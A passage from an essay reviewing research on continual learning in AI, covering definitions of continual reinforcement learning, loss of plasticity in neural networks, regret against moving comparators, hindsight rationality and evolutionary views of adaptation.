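The same 2023 paper defines a reinforcement learning problem as continual if "the best agents never stop learning". To make this precise, Abel and colleagues start with a set of basic behaviours called a *basis*, such as every policy that a network of a certain size can represent. A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each new experience. An agent is a continual learner if it can never settle permanently into behaving like a single member of the basis. A problem is continual if every agent with the highest possible performance is a continual learner.

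This definition still involves a good deal of optimisation. Finding the best agents requires ranking them by performance, and Abel and colleagues describe learning itself as an implicit search through the basis. They mean that we can interpret any agent as if it were searching, in infinitely many ways, so they make no claim about what happens inside it.

They also prove that, apart from a special case, a continual problem stops being continual if one chooses a different basis. The coastguard example shows why. If the basis contains only fixed estimates, such as "the buoy is 12 km east", she keeps switching between them and so never stops learning. If it also contains the rule "move 40% of the way towards each new reading", she can adopt that rule on the first day and never change it. Under the second basis, she has found her solution and stopped learning, although her estimates are the same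 in both cases.

Abel and colleagues reply that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice. A designer who builds a network of a certain size has already decided which policies it can represent, and a training method such as gradient descent then moves between them. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but the dependence on a basis still weakens the first step of the argument, because a single rule for updating positions can stay best for a drifting buoy even though no single position does.

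### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The coastguard's thousandth update is as easy as her first, but a neural network can get worse at learning as it keeps training. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting because the network has trouble learning new material whether or not it remembers the old.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 pictures for training and 200 others for testing. The 1,000 kinds of picture gave about half a million possible pairs, so the tasks did not run out, and they did not get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a much simpler linear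 model, or worse, depending on the step size.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using a common policy gradient method called PPO. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot's performance got worse and worse. When they kept the friction the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, but its performance then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time. Even with constant friction, the data it learned from kept changing because its behaviour did.

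Many of the networks' units, the small elements that combine inputs, had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with *continual backpropagation*, which is ordinary gradient descent except that it occasionally gives a little-used unit new random connections. In one experiment, it did this to about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. With this change, the networks kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely.

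Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. This seems too strong, because in their own experiments a penalty on large parameters, which adds no randomness, also let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 of the picture tasks.

### What later work adds

Part of the problem comes from sudden changes. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network to match pictures of handwritten digits with random labels, which they replaced with new random ones for each task. After 50 tasks, the network's accuracy was no better than chance. They then made each change gradual by blending the old label into an even spread over all the labels, then blending that spread into the new label. With 50 small steps per change, the network kept almost all of its accuracy.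 Liu and Mou suspect that the usual tests exaggerate the problem, since word meanings and many other things change gradually.

Gradual change doesn't seem to remove plasticity loss entirely. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on repeated rounds of eight languages, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language in turn. After each round, they trained a new copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved. At first, knowing other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but with enough training every model got slower at learning it. The smallest, with 5 million parameters, began to decline after the first round, and one with 83 million after the seventh.

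Three of the smaller models also declined when the eight languages were mixed in the same way throughout training. One of them took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at the start, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one after another.

Larger models trained for longer before declining. The amount of training before the decline grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.83, so doubling a model's size allows about 77% more training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues calculate that a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but they extrapolated from models with at most 314 million parameters, some of which fit the curve poorly. The effect was fairly small, and its cause is unknown. The number of inactive units grew in some models but not in the one that declined most.

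These experiments support a weaker claim than the argument's third step. When a network learns one task after another, the loss for the current task doesn't depend on how well it will learn the next one. Training that lowers this loss can therefore damage the network's ability to learn later. This is a good reason not to judge a learner only by its current loss, but one could also respond by choosing an objective that covers a longer period.

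### Adaptation as optimisation over time

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes an objective of this kind. The agent should maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, using a limited amount of computation. This objective stays the same even if the agent's policy never stops changing.

Researchers often test continual learners separately on remembering old tasks, learning new ones and using little memory. Kumar and colleagues think that a single objective would show how much each of these matters. For example, an agent that predicts electricity prices should remember a pattern that comes back every winter, if it has enough memory, but loses nothing by forgetting one that will never return.

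The coastguard's step size can be chosen in this way too. With a constant step size a, her expected squared error settles at

[(1 − a)² + 4a²] / [a(2 − a)]

This is 4.47 when a is 0.1 and 3.28 when a is 0.9. It is lowest, at about 1.56, when a is about 0.39, which is also the weight that the pilot's Kalman filter would eventually give to each reading. So the rule with this value of a is the solution to an optimisation problem, even though the rule never settles on an answer. Dohare and colleagues similarly chose the settings for continual backpropagation that gave the highest average accuracy over 5,000 tasks.

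Kumar and colleagues add that an agent with limited computing power may need to keep adapting even if its environment never changes. Similarly, a walker who can carry only one map at a time has to keep exchanging maps as she crosses a country, even though the country stays the same. If she could carry every map, she could collect them all and stop exchanging them. Whether learning ends can therefore depend on the agent's limits as well as its environment.

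### Regret against a moving comparator

*Regret* is the difference between an agent's results and those of some alternative, called the comparator. The usual comparator is the best single choice that someone could have made throughout, knowing everything that happened. A *moving* comparator can change its choice along the way:

regret = (agent's total loss) − [loss₁(u₁) + loss₂(u₂) + … + loss_T(u_T)]

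where u₁ to u_T are the comparator's choices at times 1 to T. If they all have to be the same, this is the usual kind of regret.

Suppose the commuter has two new routes, A and B. Route A takes 20 minutes and route B takes 30, but after 50 days roadworks reverse the times. Over 100 days, using either route alone takes a total of 2,500 minutes. A comparator that can switch routes once takes 2,000.

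| Commuter's rule | Total minutes | Regret against the best fixed route | Regret against a comparator that changes once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 2,500 | 0 | 500 |
| Change route after five slow trips | 2,050 | −450 | 50 |

A commuter who never adapts has no regret against a fixed comparator, but regret against a moving comparator includes the time she loses by not adapting. If the times kept reversing every 50 days, the commuter with the second rule would have five slow trips after each reversal, so her regret would average 1 minute a day and never disappear. Kumar and colleagues expect this kind of lasting regret to be normal in continual learning.

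The comparator needs some limit on how often or how far it can move. If a coin toss decided each morning which route was fast, an unlimited comparator would always take 20 minutes, while the commuter would average 25 whatever rule she followed. Her regret would reflect only her inability to predict coin tosses.

In 2024, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan left open whether regret still applies once researchers stop looking for final solutions. The commuter's case suggests that it does, and that the first step of their argument is too strong. An agent can do better or worse on an objective even when there is no choice it could settle on.

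This could be only a wider use of the word "optimisation". If we may choose the comparator after the agent has acted, we can pick one that made the same choices as the agent, and every agent will have zero regret. That would be as empty as inventing a metric to fit whatever a learner did. If we limit the allowed comparators in advance, some agents fail the test, such as the commuter who always takes route A. The reply then has content, but it concerns how well a rule performs. The commuter who changes routes after five slow trips may never have compared her rule with another.

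### A standard that does not rank agents

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) use a kind of regret that is further from optimisation. They argue that we can't estimate an agent's expected total reward if it can never return to its starting point, as is usual in life. They propose judging agents by the situations they actually get into.

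An agent is *hindsight rational* if, for every policy change on a list chosen beforehand, the average gain from making that change falls to zero over time. One such change is to always follow a particular fixed policy. The gain at each moment is how much more reward the agent would have collected from then on if it had made the change, and the average covers all moments so far. No single policy ever has to be best, and an agent that stopped learning would generally not be hindsight rational.

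Bowling and Elelimy accept that this measure cannot rank agents, because different agents get into different situations. Suppose a driver goes into a ditch on her first day and can't get out. Nothing she could do in the ditch would help, so her average regret falls towards zero. A driver who stays on the road and sometimes takes a slow route may have more regret, though most people would rather be in her position. Hindsight rationality is therefore a standard that an agent can meet or fail, not a complete objective for choosing between agents. For this reason, it supports the third step better than the buoy example does, since a single score was enough to choose the best rule for the buoy.

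### Evolution as a model of adaptation

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't define adaptation in detail. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) try to define it by comparing it with evolution. Valiant's model of evolution had an ideal rule that selection could approach. Hamidi and Deacon think that improving towards an ideal is only half of adaptation, and that the other half is an open-ended search for novelty.

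Hamidi and Deacon describe three ways in which evolution produces variety. Organisms move into new niches where they have fewer competitors. They also change their surroundings, which then favour different organisms. Finally, an organism only has to survive and reproduce, and it can do that without being the best at anything. Grass and grasshoppers both survive and reproduce, and it makes little sense to ask which is the better solution. Hamidi and Deacon also cite theories that patterns of activity in a single brain go through a similar process of variation and selection, in which case this kind of adaptation would not need many generations.

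They call the search for novelty "objective-free", which is questionable. A program that searches for novelty usually has to measure how much each candidate differs from earlier ones, and it favours those that differ most. That measure is an objective, although its values change as the collection of earlier candidates grows. Survival can also serve as a constraint, like the limit on fuel in an engineering problem. Their proposal describes a search with no final solution, but it doesn't show that adaptation can do without objectives.

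Hamidi and Deacon also want to explain where an agent's goals come from. They think evolution can't be the whole explanation, because it requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They turn to *autogenesis*, a theory of the origin of life. In its simplest model, some molecules speed up one another's production, and a by-product forms a shell around them. The shell keeps the molecules together, and if it breaks, they can produce the material to rebuild it. Such a system can succeed or fail at preserving itself without a designer having given it that goal.

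They admit they haven't shown how a process like this could give rise to selection in a brain, and they offer only a template for an explanation. They don't provide a learning rule or say how an agent should divide its effort between improving what it does and trying something new, so the coastguard could not use their theory to choose between a step size of 0.1 and one of 0.4.
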